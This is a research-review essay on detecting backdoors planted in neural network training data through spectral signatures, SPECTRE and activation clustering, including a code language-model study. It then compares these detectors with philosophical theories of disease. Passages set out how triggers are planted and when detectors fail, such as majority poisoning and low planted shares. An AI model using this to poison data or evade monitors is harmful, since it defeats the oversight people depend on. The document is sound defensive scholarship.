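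Tran and colleagues also measured the signature. For the bird class, adding the marked planes raised the top singular value, a measure of spread along *v*, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The method did not work on the raw pixels. They suggest that training leads a network to amplify whatever predicts the label, and a trigger predicts it very well.

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this procedure never checks whether a class contains planted images. If the defender expects up to 500 planted images, step 6 removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 deleted images are genuine. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed in the experiments, so the loss seems tolerable on CIFAR-10.

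### When the shift is not the main direction

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the clean examples above had a variance of 9 along some direction unrelated to the trigger, that direction would be the top singular vector, because the planted examples raise the variance along the shift only to 5.75. The planted examples would then get ordinary scores. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that spectral signatures often lie in low-variance directions, which the top singular vector does not capture.

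SPECTRE rescales the activations so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. The variance of 9 shrinks to 1, the variance along the shift stays at 5.75, and the top singular vector points along the shift again. But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of the whole mixture would also shrink the 5.75 to 1 and erase the signature. SPECTRE therefore reduces the activations to at most about 100 dimensions, then estimates the clean covariance with a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small corrupted share of the data. Its guarantee assumes that the clean activations are Gaussian.

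After whitening, the squared length of an activation is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the estimated clean centre. SPECTRE's score has a parameter that adjusts it between this distance, which weights all directions equally, and the squared projection onto the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues chose an intermediate value.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with pictures of trucks labelled as deer. In some attacks they split the planted images into groups, each with a different pixel mark, which spreads the signature over several directions. At test time they used all the marks together. In a periodic attack, the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. The table gives the share of marked test images that the retrained network still labelled as deer.

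| Planted images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, one pixel mark | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250, one pixel mark | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 500, two pixel marks | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| 250, three pixel marks | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| 500, periodic | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

Spectral signatures failed here with 250 planted images, although Tran and colleagues usually removed nearly all of the planted images at that number, so the result seems to depend on the trigger and the training run. SPECTRE needed its robust estimate. With 125 planted images and three marks, whitening with the ordinary covariance removed 37 of them, while the full method removed 123.

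Hayase and colleagues also tested planted images with correct labels, using photographs of deer that were distorted to make them harder to recognise and had a patch in each corner as the trigger. With one type of distortion and 125 planted images, spectral signatures removed none of them and SPECTRE removed all. To find the attacked class, SPECTRE picks the one whose examples have the highest average score. It picked correctly for every attack that had succeeded on more than a third of marked test images. However, it picks a class even if nobody has planted anything, and the defender has to supply the expected number of planted examples.

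The best number of directions also varies with the attack. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) attacked language models that summarize Python functions. Each planted function contained a trigger, such as a line of code that does nothing, and was paired with the same reassuring summary. They combined three kinds of trigger with planted shares of 1%, 5% and 10% to make nine attacks, and tested 28 versions of spectral signatures against each. The versions differed in the number of directions (singular vectors), the model that supplied the activations and the share of examples removed.

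The usual setting of ten singular vectors was not the best in six of the nine attacks. In those six, the best setting lowered the attack's success rate after cleaning by about 42 percentage points on average. In one attack with 5% planted, the rate fell from 100% to 4.3%. At a planted share of 1%, settings with ten or more vectors left an average success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for settings with one to three. A possible explanation is that, by the mixture formula, the variance along the shift is only 1.99 when *e* = 0.01 and the shift is 10, so many natural directions may have more variance.

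Le and colleagues recommend one to three vectors at the higher planted shares, but the evidence for that is weaker. At 5%, the average success rates were 75.9% with few vectors and 82.2% with many, a difference well within the margins of error. At 10%, both averages were above 90%. A newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, was also hard to clean at a share of 1%. Raising the number of vectors from 10 to 50 cut the success of one trigger from 100% to 50%, but another still worked every time.

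They also found that the share of planted examples caught poorly predicts whether the backdoor will survive retraining. Its rank correlation with successful defence was 0.31, against 0.76 for the share of kept examples that are clean. A defender can't calculate either share without knowing which examples are planted, and choosing the number of vectors requires an estimate of how much of the data is planted.

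### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reasoned that the network gives planted and genuine examples the same label for different reasons, and they expected this difference to appear in the activations. The network recognises a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but a planted one by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker.

Activation clustering also trains a network on the suspect set, then collects the last hidden layer's activations for each label. Distances are less informative in very high dimensions, so the method reduces each activation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources of variation. It then divides the examples into two clusters with the *k*-means algorithm, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats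 until nothing changes.

*k*-means always returns the specified number of clusters, so it also splits clean classes in two. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer several ways to judge whether a split indicates planted examples, including comparing the clusters' sizes. If 15% of a class is planted, one cluster should hold about 15% of the examples, whereas clean classes tended to split more evenly, with 70/30 the most uneven split. The defender sets an upper limit on the share that an attacker could have planted and suspects any cluster smaller than that.

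Another is how well two clusters fit the data, measured by the silhouette score. This score is the average of (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*) over all examples, where *a* is an example's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the other cluster. It is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 when a single group has been split arbitrarily. Clean classes scored at most 0.11. Most classes with planted examples scored at least 0.13, but two scored 0.09 and 0.10. If the score is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as planted, assuming that an attacker cannot supply more than half of a class.

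Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had most success with a test that trains a new network without one cluster and then uses it to label the examples in that cluster. The new network mostly gave genuine examples their existing label and planted ones the label of the class they came from. For each cluster, the researchers divided the number of examples that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other class. The ratio was at most 0.13 for planted clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. This test checks the labels and does not depend on which cluster is smaller, but it requires retraining and relies on the planted examples being mislabelled.

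They tested the clustering on three datasets. The first was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the trigger was a few inverted pixels in a corner and each planted digit was labeled as the next digit up. With 10% planted, the clusters correctly separated planted from clean digits for 99.97% of examples, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw images. The separation was perfect on traffic signs with a sticky note as the trigger and on film reviews that ended in a nonsense signature.

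Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also tested whether the method would mistake natural variety for an attack. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and planted other digits in it. The clusters still separated planted from genuine digits almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that the network didn't need to distinguish 7, 8 and 9, which shared a label, but did need to distinguish the merged class from the planted digits' original classes. Tran and colleagues got a similar result when they merged cats and dogs into a class of pets and planted cars in it. One round of spectral signatures removed every planted car.

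### When the planted examples are the majority

Both methods assume that the planted examples are the smaller group. In the covariance formula for spectral signatures, *e*(1 − *e*) is the same for a planted share of 5% and a share of 95%. In the worked example with *e* = 0.95, the variance along the shift is therefore still 5.75, and the top singular vector is the same. But the overall mean is now 9.5 from the clean centre and 0.5 from the planted one. The detector deletes the clean examples, because an example at the clean centre scores about 90 and one at the planted centre scores 0.25.

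At *e* = 0.5, the variance along the shift reaches its maximum of 26, so the signature is strongest. But both centres are 5 from the overall mean and score 25, so the score doesn't separate the groups.

A recent experiment comes close to this case. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) planted marked images, all with the same label, that made up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set and half of their class. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of marked test images. The AUROC of spectral signatures fell to 0.545, a drop Tamang describes as unexplained. The tie at *e* = 0.5 predicts an AUROC of about 0.5. Perfect separation would have given 0.78, because Tamang converts the scores to ranks within each class before combining the classes.

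Activation clustering flagged nothing in the same experiment. Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class, and both halves of an even split would exceed that limit. When planted images made up 5% of the training set, or a third of the target class, it had caught 96% of them.

An attacker needed 5,000 images to make up half of a CIFAR-10 class, but a few dozen might be enough in a dataset with small classes. A Mahalanobis detector also depends on what is common in its reference set, so failures in that set can affect what it treats as normal.

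### Does a minority have to be planted?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering find a minority subgroup whose activations are separated from those of other examples with the same label. To conclude that an attacker planted this subgroup, the defender needs a further assumption, justified by knowledge of the attacker or the data.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed the trained network towards the answer "cat". Triggers can also occur without an attacker. Placing a small picture of a tennis ball in another image is enough to make a network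 trained on the unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball".

In place of the usual assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is strong if adding one more example that contains it greatly changes the network's output on other examples that contain it. They reason that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one instead.

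Clean data can also trigger the detectors. When Tamang trained five networks on clean CIFAR-10 data, activation clustering flagged no images for three of them, but 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images for the other two. The 35% limit would also have flagged the clean MNIST classes that split 70/30 in Chen, Carvalho and colleagues' experiments. On larger image datasets, *PiDAn* (2022) found that the silhouette scores of clean and attacked classes both ranged from about 0.08 to 0.14, so a high score could not identify the attacked class.

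This assumption is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant splits every class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious, whatever its size, so honest participants also contribute suspicious examples. A generator learns to imitate these examples, and the server then trains the shared model to give no definite answer to the imitations. The backdoor's success rate fell to as low as 3.88% while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 91%, though this average could hide damage to a small, genuine subgroup.

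Other researchers use nearly the same calculation to find subgroups on which a network performs poorly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) applied *k*-means to the activations within each diagnostic class and looked for clusters with very different error rates. On chest X-rays, some clusters had a high proportion of patients with chest drains. Nobody had planted these images, and a hospital would want the network to read them correctly. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) clustered a network's activations, then retrained the network to improve on its worst clusters. An activation-clustering defence could delete the same examples if their cluster were small enough.

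## Which theory of malfunction do these detectors imply?

A defence that deletes the smaller cluster of a class treats the examples in that cluster as faulty because there are few of them. Hardly any engineer would defend that as a general principle, but anyone who takes a detector's alarm as a sign of malfunction relies on a similar one. Philosophers of medicine have spent decades on the same question about bodies, asking when an unusual organ is diseased. Their theories help to identify the idea of malfunction that this interpretation of an alarm assumes, and to explain why few people in medicine defend it.

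### Why rarity is not enough

The simplest theory is purely statistical and equates disease, or malfunction, with being sufficiently unusual for one's kind. The philosopher Christopher Boorse (1975) rejected it in *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness* because unusual strength and unusual eye colours are not unhealthy, while tooth decay and minor lung irritation are unhealthy despite being nearly universal.

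Boorse based the standard of health on biological function, meaning what a part typically contributes to its owner's survival and reproduction. He wanted a standard that was factual without being merely statistical. Most writers of the time had concluded that the standard must come from human values, and that calling a condition unhealthy partly condemns it. Boorse disagreed because biologists study the diseases of fruit flies and sharks without assuming that the health of either is a good thing, and a man who wants to stay out of the army may be glad of his flat feet, even though they are a disease.

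### Boorse's biostatistical theory

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, turned this idea into a definition with four clauses.

1. The reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design, specifically an age group of one sex of a species.
2. The normal function of a part is its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction within that class.
3. A healthy organism's parts are ready to perform all their normal functions, on typical occasions, with at least typical efficiency.
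4. A disease is an internal state that reduces one of these abilities below typical efficiency.

This theory uses statistics to determine which contribution is typical of a part and how efficiently the part typically makes it. Efficiency within or above a central range is normal, and only efficiency below that range counts as disease. A long-distance runner's heart is therefore healthy even though it is unusual.

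Boorse's reply to the apparent counterexample of the thyroid gland, where too much hormone is as harmful as too little, was that the gland's function is to secrete the right amount for the body's current needs. An overactive thyroid therefore performs its function badly. On this view, a body can have too much of a process but never too much of a function. This also explains why some traits have a disease at each end of the scale, while others, such as night vision, have one only at the low end.

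The reference class matters because the same inability can be normal in one group and a disease in another. A baby who can't walk, for example, is healthy. The theory treats traits that come in several forms separately. Humans typically have type A, B, AB or O blood, so having the rarest of the four is not a disease. The word "ready" in the third clause covers functions that a body performs only occasionally. A haemophiliac who is never cut is still ill, because their blood is not ready to clot.

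Boorse knew that the definition misclassified universal diseases. If polluted air irritated everyone's lungs, irritated lungs would be typical and would count as healthy. He therefore widened the fourth clause to include any limitation on functional ability that environmental agents cause. The wider version still can't count a universal genetic condition as a disease, and it classifies the normal decline of old age as healthy because older people form their own reference class.

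Boorse also considered a simpler definition, in which a disease is any departure from the normal bodily structure of the reference class. He rejected it because superior functioning involves abnormal structure as much as inferior functioning does, so the definition would count both as diseases.

### What selection favoured

The main rival to Boorse's theory is the selected-effect theory, developed by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. It defines a part's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts exist because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, so a heart is supposed to pump blood. A part malfunctions if it can't produce its selected effect, however many other parts of the same kind also fail.

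Griffiths and Matthewson (2016), in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, defend this theory for medicine. They use a version based on the recent selection that has kept a trait in a population, not on the trait's distant origin. Boorse had objected that selection changes. When soot blackens a woodland, for example, light-coloured moths no longer blend in, but the theory gives no exact date on which camouflage stops being the function of their colour. Griffiths and Matthewson accept that the boundary is vague but see no reason the boundaries of disease should be sharp.

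By-products and leftovers are harder for the theory to handle. The human appendix may have no recent selected function, yet appendicitis is a disease. Jerome Wakefield, whose own theory of disorder combines lost function with harm, replied that the fault lies in the inflamed tissue, which does have a function. Griffiths and Matthewson find this somewhat ad hoc. They argue that if a theory helps settle disputed cases, a few odd results in marginal cases are acceptable.

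Training is the closest thing a neural network has to natural selection, since it keeps the changes that reduce errors on the training examples. One could therefore say that a network is supposed to do whatever its training rewarded. But then a planted backdoor is not a malfunction. If training rewarded a network for reading a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit, the network performs its selected function when it does so. The network's owner would disagree. One could side with the owner by counting only the training that the owner intended, but then whether the network malfunctions would depend on the owner's intention as well as on its history of selection.

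### Where low performance becomes defective

Many functions can be performed better or worse, so both theories need a way to tell poor performance from failure. Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, calls this the line-drawing problem and illustrates it with a 70-year-old, Mr. Smith. A heart's ejection fraction is the share of its blood it pumps out with each beat, and the average is about 60%. After a heart attack, Mr. Smith's was 50%, which is still normal. Some years later it fell to 20%, fluid leaked into his lungs, and his doctors diagnosed heart failure. Both theories must explain what determines the point between 50% and 20% at which his heart began to malfunction.

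Schwartz argues that natural selection does not draw a line between normal and defective variants, because it only ranks variants against each other. He imagines five inherited variants whose carriers can expect 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours the second over the first, but it also favours the fifth over the second, and the ranking does not show where variants become defective. Griffiths and Matthewson agree that defenders of their theory have neglected the problem, but answer that evolutionary biologists already study how much of its limited resources an organism should devote to each trait at each age. They say this gives a standard other than beating every competitor.

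Boorse held that the cut-off could only be a convention, such as some distance below the average. He thought this did little harm, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Schwartz shows that such a cut-off can classify healthy cases as defective and defective cases as healthy. If the ejection fractions of all 20-year-old men lay between 50% and 70%, all of their hearts would pump enough blood, but a rule based on frequency would still label the lowest 1% or 2% defective. Serious hip dysplasia affects more than 30% of the dogs in some breeds, and about 16% of people over 85 have dementia of the Alzheimer's type. A cut-off two standard deviations below the average, which marks off about 2.3% of a bell curve, would classify most of these cases as healthy.

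Schwartz takes account of consequences as well as frequency. He imagines two areas of the brain that control movement and lose cells with age. Among men of 70, those in the lowest 30% for the first area have symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but for the second area only those in the lowest 2% do. Doctors would surely call 30% of the first areas defective and 2% of the second. The consequences must affect some activity that has long been standard in the species, so a man whose ejection fraction only hurts his vanity isn't ill. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that frequency no longer plays any role in this proposal, and that requiring the activity to be long standard reintroduces natural selection.

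Malfunction is easier to define for manufactured things than for organisms. Schwartz describes a laser printer model whose units print between 8 and 12 pages a minute when they leave the factory. Whether 8 is acceptable depends on the manufacturer's specifications, the promises in the advertising and what buyers generally understand. The European Commission's draft definition of an AI malfunction similarly refers to the system's intended purpose and documented performance. So neural networks have a source of norms that organisms lack, and it does not depend on how common a behavior is. But those norms apply to what the system does, and nobody writes specifications for its internal activations.

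### When most of the population is sick

The best-known objection to statistical theories is that a disease can become typical. Body lice, for example, were once almost universal among humans. If type 2 diabetes keeps spreading, its effects could become typical of some populations, and Griffiths and Matthewson find it odd to say that they would then stop being a disease. The problem is worse if a part fails completely in nearly everyone. If nearly all hearts stopped pumping, pumping would no longer be their typical contribution, so on Boorse's definition it would no longer be their function, and a heart that didn't pump would not be failing at anything.

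Boorse replied that the clause about environmental causes covers infections and poisons, although he later considered dropping it. He also argued that conditions typical of old age, such as some hardening of the arteries, are diseases only when they are excessive for the patient's age, and that medicine is wrong to call them diseases otherwise. More recently he considered comparing everyone with young adults. Griffiths and Matthewson object that this would make much of normal childhood and ageing pathological.

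Others have tried to repair the theory. Kraemer (2013), in *Statistical theories of functions and the problem of epidemic disease*, sets the normal range at two standard deviations either side of the mean of a trait's effects, and argues that a new statistical theory can handle epidemics. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, reads Boorse as needing statistics only to find the median level of efficiency, which natural selection will usually have made adequate. Disease is then functioning much worse than that median, whether 1% or 30% of the population does so. This answers Schwartz's example of the dogs, but a disease that affected more than half of a population could lower the median.

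Hausman also points out that someone has to say which levels of efficiency are better before anyone can count how many people function at each level, and this applies directly to detectors. A blood test may show that Jack's thyroid produces an unusually large amount of hormone and Jill's an unusually small amount. To tell whose thyroid is doing its job worse, we need to know what the hormones do for the rest of the body, which statistics on hormone levels can't tell us.

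Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, goes further and draws the line between normal function and dysfunction by what other parts of the body need. If a heart pumps enough blood to keep the other systems going, its level is normal, however many hearts do better or worse. The selected-effect theory has no difficulty with epidemics, because every heart in a population can fail to do what selection favoured hearts for doing. Most of the successful replies rely less on frequency.

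| Theory | What makes a part defective | A rare part that works well | A failure that most of the population shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely statistical | It is unusual enough | Defective | Normal |
| Boorse's biostatistical theory | It performs a function much less efficiently than is typical | Normal | Normal, unless the environment caused it |
| Selected-effect | It can't do what selection favoured it for | Normal | Defective |
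| Schwartz's proposal | It performs poorly, judged by frequency and consequences together | Normal | Can be defective |

### Which parts of Boorse's theory does a detector have?

A detector has a counterpart for about half of Boorse's definition.

| In Boorse's theory | In an activation detector |
|---|---|
| Reference class | Reference set, or the examples in it with the same label |
| Trait of an organ | Activation at a chosen layer and token |
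| Distribution of efficiency | Distribution of activations |
| Conventional cut-off | Threshold |
| Function of the part | None |
| A better and a worse direction | None |

The detectors closely resemble Boorse's theory in how they define normality. A builder has to choose a reference set much as Boorse had to choose a reference class. The version of the Mahalanobis distance with one Gaussian per class resembles his treatment of blood types. Normal blood can be any of A, B, AB or O, and a normal activation can be near the mean for any class, such as cats or trucks. A threshold that 1% of ordinary examples exceed also reproduces Schwartz's problem of the healthy 20-year-olds.

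Like Boorse's theory, the detectors also concern internal processes. Boorse pointed out that a strong man with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands fail, may lift only as much as a healthy man of ordinary strength, so only an examination of the glands reveals the difference. Engineers want to read activations for a similar reason, since a network can produce the same answer by a sound method or a faulty one.

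But an activation is a state of the network, not a measure of how well any part works. It is closer to a hormone level than to a thyroid's efficiency. The Mahalanobis formula has no term for what the activation contributes to later layers, the answer or anything the network is for. A detector therefore has no counterpart to Boorse's second clause, on which the third and fourth depend.

Mahalanobis distance therefore doesn't distinguish better deviations from worse ones. Suppose ejection fractions in some group have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. A patient at 45 and an athlete at 75 are both three standard deviations from the mean, so both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9. A detector would flag both or neither, although only the patient would be ill under Boorse's theory.

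If the measurement is a single number, this problem can be fixed by ignoring deviations on the high side. But an activation in a large language model has thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which directions correspond to better processing. Finding out would require examples of good and bad processing, which these detectors are meant to do without. If a network that usually estimates the answers to long multiplications worked one out exactly, its activations might be unusual enough for the detector to flag the improvement.

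An activation detector used as a criterion of malfunction implies the purely statistical theory that Boorse rejected in 1975, rather than his own theory. The detector's version is very similar to the structural form that he rejected again in 1977. Boorse's answers to his critics can't be used to defend this criterion, because they rely on function. He can say that the runner's heart is healthy because it pumps well, but the detector includes nothing that corresponds to pumping well.

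Many detectors compare each new input with a reference set collected earlier. If a failure with unusual activations later becomes common, as a disease does in an epidemic, it can still raise the alarm because the reference set has not changed. Johnston and colleagues designed their experiments for this situation, assuming that trusted examples were available but not that the faulty answers would be rare among the rest. Comparing inputs with a trusted set resembles Boorse's idea of comparing everyone with young adults. A detector loses this advantage if the builder updates the reference set with recent inputs that include the failures. Spectral signatures and activation clustering lack the advantage from the start because they use the suspect data as their reference set.

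### Is a detector only an instrument?

But an engineer can use a detector of unusual activations without believing that unusual activations are malfunctions, just as a doctor can use a thermometer without believing that illness is a high temperature. In his discussion of Boorse, Schramme similarly separates the question of what makes a level of functioning defective from the question of how researchers find out about it. He argues that statistics helps answer the second question and that Boorse was wrong to use it to answer the first. On his account, high blood pressure is causally associated with heart and kidney disease and can be a sign of dysfunction, but is not itself a dysfunction.

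Researchers who work on anomaly detection usually write as if an anomaly were only evidence of malfunction. Johnston and colleagues only hypothesize that faulty processing produces statistical outliers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduced the kind of model they tested, describes anomalies as things that "suggest model output should not be trusted". Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, want to flag abnormal processing that "warrants further scrutiny", and they expect other methods to examine what is flagged. They also point out that detectors based on activations all assume that abnormal mechanisms leave detectable traces in the activations. Their own method avoids this assumption by comparing how the network's errors change when its settings change.

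Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, states even more explicitly that high anomaly scores "do not, by definition, mean malicious intent". The paper studies software that looks for employees who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files before they leave. A language model learns from records of ordinary working days, and a day's anomaly score measures how badly the model predicts that day's record. A score can be high because the day was unusual for that worker, because the worker differs from the people in the training records, or because some fields in the record are hard to predict. In tests on simulated records, leaving the fields about the worker and the calendar out of the score made it better at distinguishing an insider's days of misuse from the same person's other days, so part of the original score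 had nothing to do with misuse. This detector scores text rather than activations, but the inference from a high score to a fault is the same.

The reply is enough to clear these researchers of believing the purely statistical theory. But if a detector is an instrument, it has to measure something that people can identify in another way. Doctors could find out what a fever indicates because they had other means of telling who was ill. Boorse mentions a textbook that gave 95 millimetres of mercury as the highest normal diastolic blood pressure, the pressure between heartbeats, and suggests that the limit may reflect higher rates of illness and death above it. A limit set that way includes information about harm, whereas a detector's builder usually sets its threshold using normal examples alone. That threshold determines how often ordinary inputs will raise an alarm, but not how often an alarm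 will accompany a failure.

Chen and colleagues draw this distinction in the theoretical part of their work on safe and unsafe prompts. They ask whether their detector can learn the shape of the safe activations from a limited sample and, separately, whether that shape helps tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Their theorem addresses only the first question. It gives conditions under which a detector fitted to a sample will nearly always agree, on safe inputs, with one fitted to the whole safe population. Whether the shape separates safe from unsafe prompts also depends on what the unsafe ones look like, which safe examples alone cannot show.

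Anyone who adopts the instrument reply therefore accepts that rarity and malfunction are distinct and that only evidence can show whether they are linked. The link could hold for one network, layer and reference set and fail for another. The purely statistical theory needs no such evidence, because on that theory an unusual activation is a malfunction by definition.

### Does the standard come from the trusted examples?

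Another reply is that the trusted examples, not the statistics, were always meant to supply the standard. Keenan and colleagues write that their trusted set, which contains examples on which the network is known to behave normally, "serves to define the 'normal' behavior". If a builder has checked the examples, distance from them is distance from known good behaviour, not just from common behaviour. Chen and colleagues, for instance, assembled about 206,000 examples per model from general and instruction-following data and the safe portions of safety benchmarks.

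Medicine has the same practice. Boorse noticed that medical writers often describe their normal values as those of the average *healthy* person, not the average person. He called this unfortunate for anyone who hopes to define health by statistics, because whoever collects the values must already know who is healthy. Likewise, a curated reference set contains a norm, but that norm came from whoever judged the examples, using some standard other than the detector's.

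If Johnston and colleagues had fitted the same detectors to Bob's questions instead of Alice's, they would have tended to give high scores to the correct answers. The Mahalanobis distance works equally well with either set of questions, and only the person choosing the set knows which one is good.

The reply improves on the purely statistical theory because it keeps known failures out of the definition of normal. But checking the members of a set establishes nothing about inputs outside it. If every patient in a sample is healthy, it doesn't follow that a person unlike all of them is sick. That would follow only if the sample included every way of being healthy, or at least something close to each, and people who build detectors can seldom assemble a reference set that complete. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* uses only easy questions as its reference and then tests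 the detector on hard ones, because in practice people may be able to check only the easy cases. As a result, even correct answers to hard questions differ from the reference set.

Sometimes a curated set differs from the test cases in unintended ways. In two of Johnston and colleagues' question sets, one on science and one on city populations, the answer was "true" for nearly all the easy, trusted questions and "false" for nearly all the hard test questions. They described the shift as extreme and unintended, and kept the data to see how the detectors would perform. The trusted examples correctly represented correct answers, but they also made "true" part of what counted as normal.

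Philosophers call a version of this the reference-class problem. Boorse divided people by age and sex because normal physiology differs between these groups. Griffiths and Matthewson, following Elselijn Kingma, object that this is circular, since it uses a notion of normal difference to define what is normal. They claim that the selected-effect theory does better because it takes its groups from the lineages that explain why a trait exists. Someone building a detector has no such independent basis for choosing a reference set. Few people would doubt that Feng and colleagues were right to add Swahili conversations to theirs, but they did so because they already knew that the conversations were safe.

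Curators also tend to check a network's outputs and not the processing that produced them. A network may answer an easy question correctly by a poor method that happens to work on easy questions, just as a strong man weakened by Addison's disease may still have ordinary strength. If so, the poor method enters the reference set as trusted, and the detector will score later uses of it as normal. To rule this out, the curator would have to inspect the network's processing for each trusted example, which is the task the detector was supposed to make easier.

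### When an alarm becomes a verdict

Whether the instrument reply holds in practice depends on what supervisors do with the examples a detector flags. Johnston and colleagues suggest that supervisors could use detectors to find anomalous training examples "so they can be investigated or discarded". Investigation may show that half of the flagged examples were fine. If supervisors discard the examples without investigating, they never learn this, and training proceeds as if every unusual example were faulty. Spectral-signature defences discard a fixed number of images from every class, including classes that nobody has attacked.

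Chen and colleagues' algorithm labels high-scoring prompts "UNSAFE", but they acknowledge that harmless kinds of input may also score high if they are scarce in the safe data. If a person or a second system reviews the flagged prompts, the label means only that a prompt needs checking. But a chatbot that automatically refuses every flagged prompt in effect treats any prompt unlike the safe data as unsafe.

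Medicine has thresholds that work this way, sometimes for good reasons. Schramme notes that a disease label can give patients access to publicly funded treatment, so administrators need a yes or no even when the underlying condition comes in degrees. Griffiths and Matthewson give the examples of body-mass limits for obesity and blood-glucose limits for diabetes. People can revise a medical limit because they can find out what happens to patients on either side of it. They can revise a detector's threshold in the same way only if someone records which alarms turned out to indicate real failures.

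Counting alarms can have the same effect as acting on them. If a company reports the number of alarms as the number of malfunctions, it can lower that number by adding examples to the reference set, without changing the network. The absence of an alarm can also be taken to mean that the network worked correctly. A supervisor who checks only what the detector flags will accept every failure with ordinary activations, and the records won't suggest that the detector missed any.

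Angdembay cites guidance from CERT, a cybersecurity centre, on responding to insider threats. The guidance separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry meant to confirm or refute it. An inquiry can refute an alarm only if the investigators have a standard other than the anomaly score, such as a correct answer, a specification or evidence of harm.

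## When is unusualness good evidence of failure?

An alarm is evidence of failure if failing computations set it off more often than working ones do. Suppose a detector flags 5% of the cases in which a network works and 80% of those in which it fails. An alarm is then strong evidence of failure, because it is 16 times as likely when the network fails. If the detector flags 5% of both, an alarm is no evidence of failure. The threshold determines the alarm rate for working cases, but the rate for failures also depends on where the failing activations lie.

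### Comparing two densities

Let p_work(*z*) be the density of an activation *z* among cases in which the network works, and p_fail(*z*) its density among failures. The likelihood ratio is

LR(*z*) = p_fail(*z*) / p_work(*z*).

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, of all the tests that flag a given percentage of working cases, the one that flags the cases with the highest ratios catches the most failures. Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that ranking cases by this ratio therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC.

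A density detector uses only the denominator of the ratio, flagging activations for which p_work is small. This gives the same ranking as the ratio only if p_fail is constant over the whole space. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), a paper on networks that monitor oil flow in pipelines, proposed using a constant in place of the unknown p_fail.

Suppose an activation is a single number whose values in working cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A detector that flags anything more than 1.96 from zero has a false-positive rate of 5%. The table compares this detector with the best possible test at the same rate, for three kinds of failure.

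| Where the failures lie | Caught by the rarity detector | Caught by the best test |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between −10 and 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Bell curve around 2, variance 1 | 52% | 64% |
| Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0% | 47% |

In the first row, the rarity detector is the best test. The second row is Li and colleagues' example again, in which the detector wastes half of its false alarms on very negative numbers. The third row is an example from Zhang and Wischik with a specific number filled in. The failures are concentrated in the middle of the normal range, where they are ten times as dense as working cases, and the detector gives them its lowest scores. Its AUROC is 0.06, far worse than guessing. A network might fail this way if it went into the same typical internal state for every input it couldn't handle.

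Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed that anyone who builds a density detector is making a guess about the failures, even if unintentionally. They define anomalies as points where the data's density, relative to a background distribution, falls below a threshold. Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour methods implicitly assume that the background is uniform. Steinwart and colleagues proved that finding the low-density region is the same problem as training a classifier to distinguish real reference examples from artificial points drawn from the background, which serve as the builder's assumed failures. In the example above, an ideal classifier trained on 46% reference examples and 54% points spread evenly between −10 and 10 would put its boundaries at ±1.96, the same as the detector's threshold.

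Whether anomalies are spread evenly depends on the coordinates, as density does. For example, cubes with evenly spread edge lengths do not have evenly spread volumes. Steinwart and colleagues allow that an even spread may seem a reasonable guess if one knows nothing more. Because of this dependence on coordinates, though, fitting the same detector to two layers of a network amounts to making two different guesses about how the network fails.

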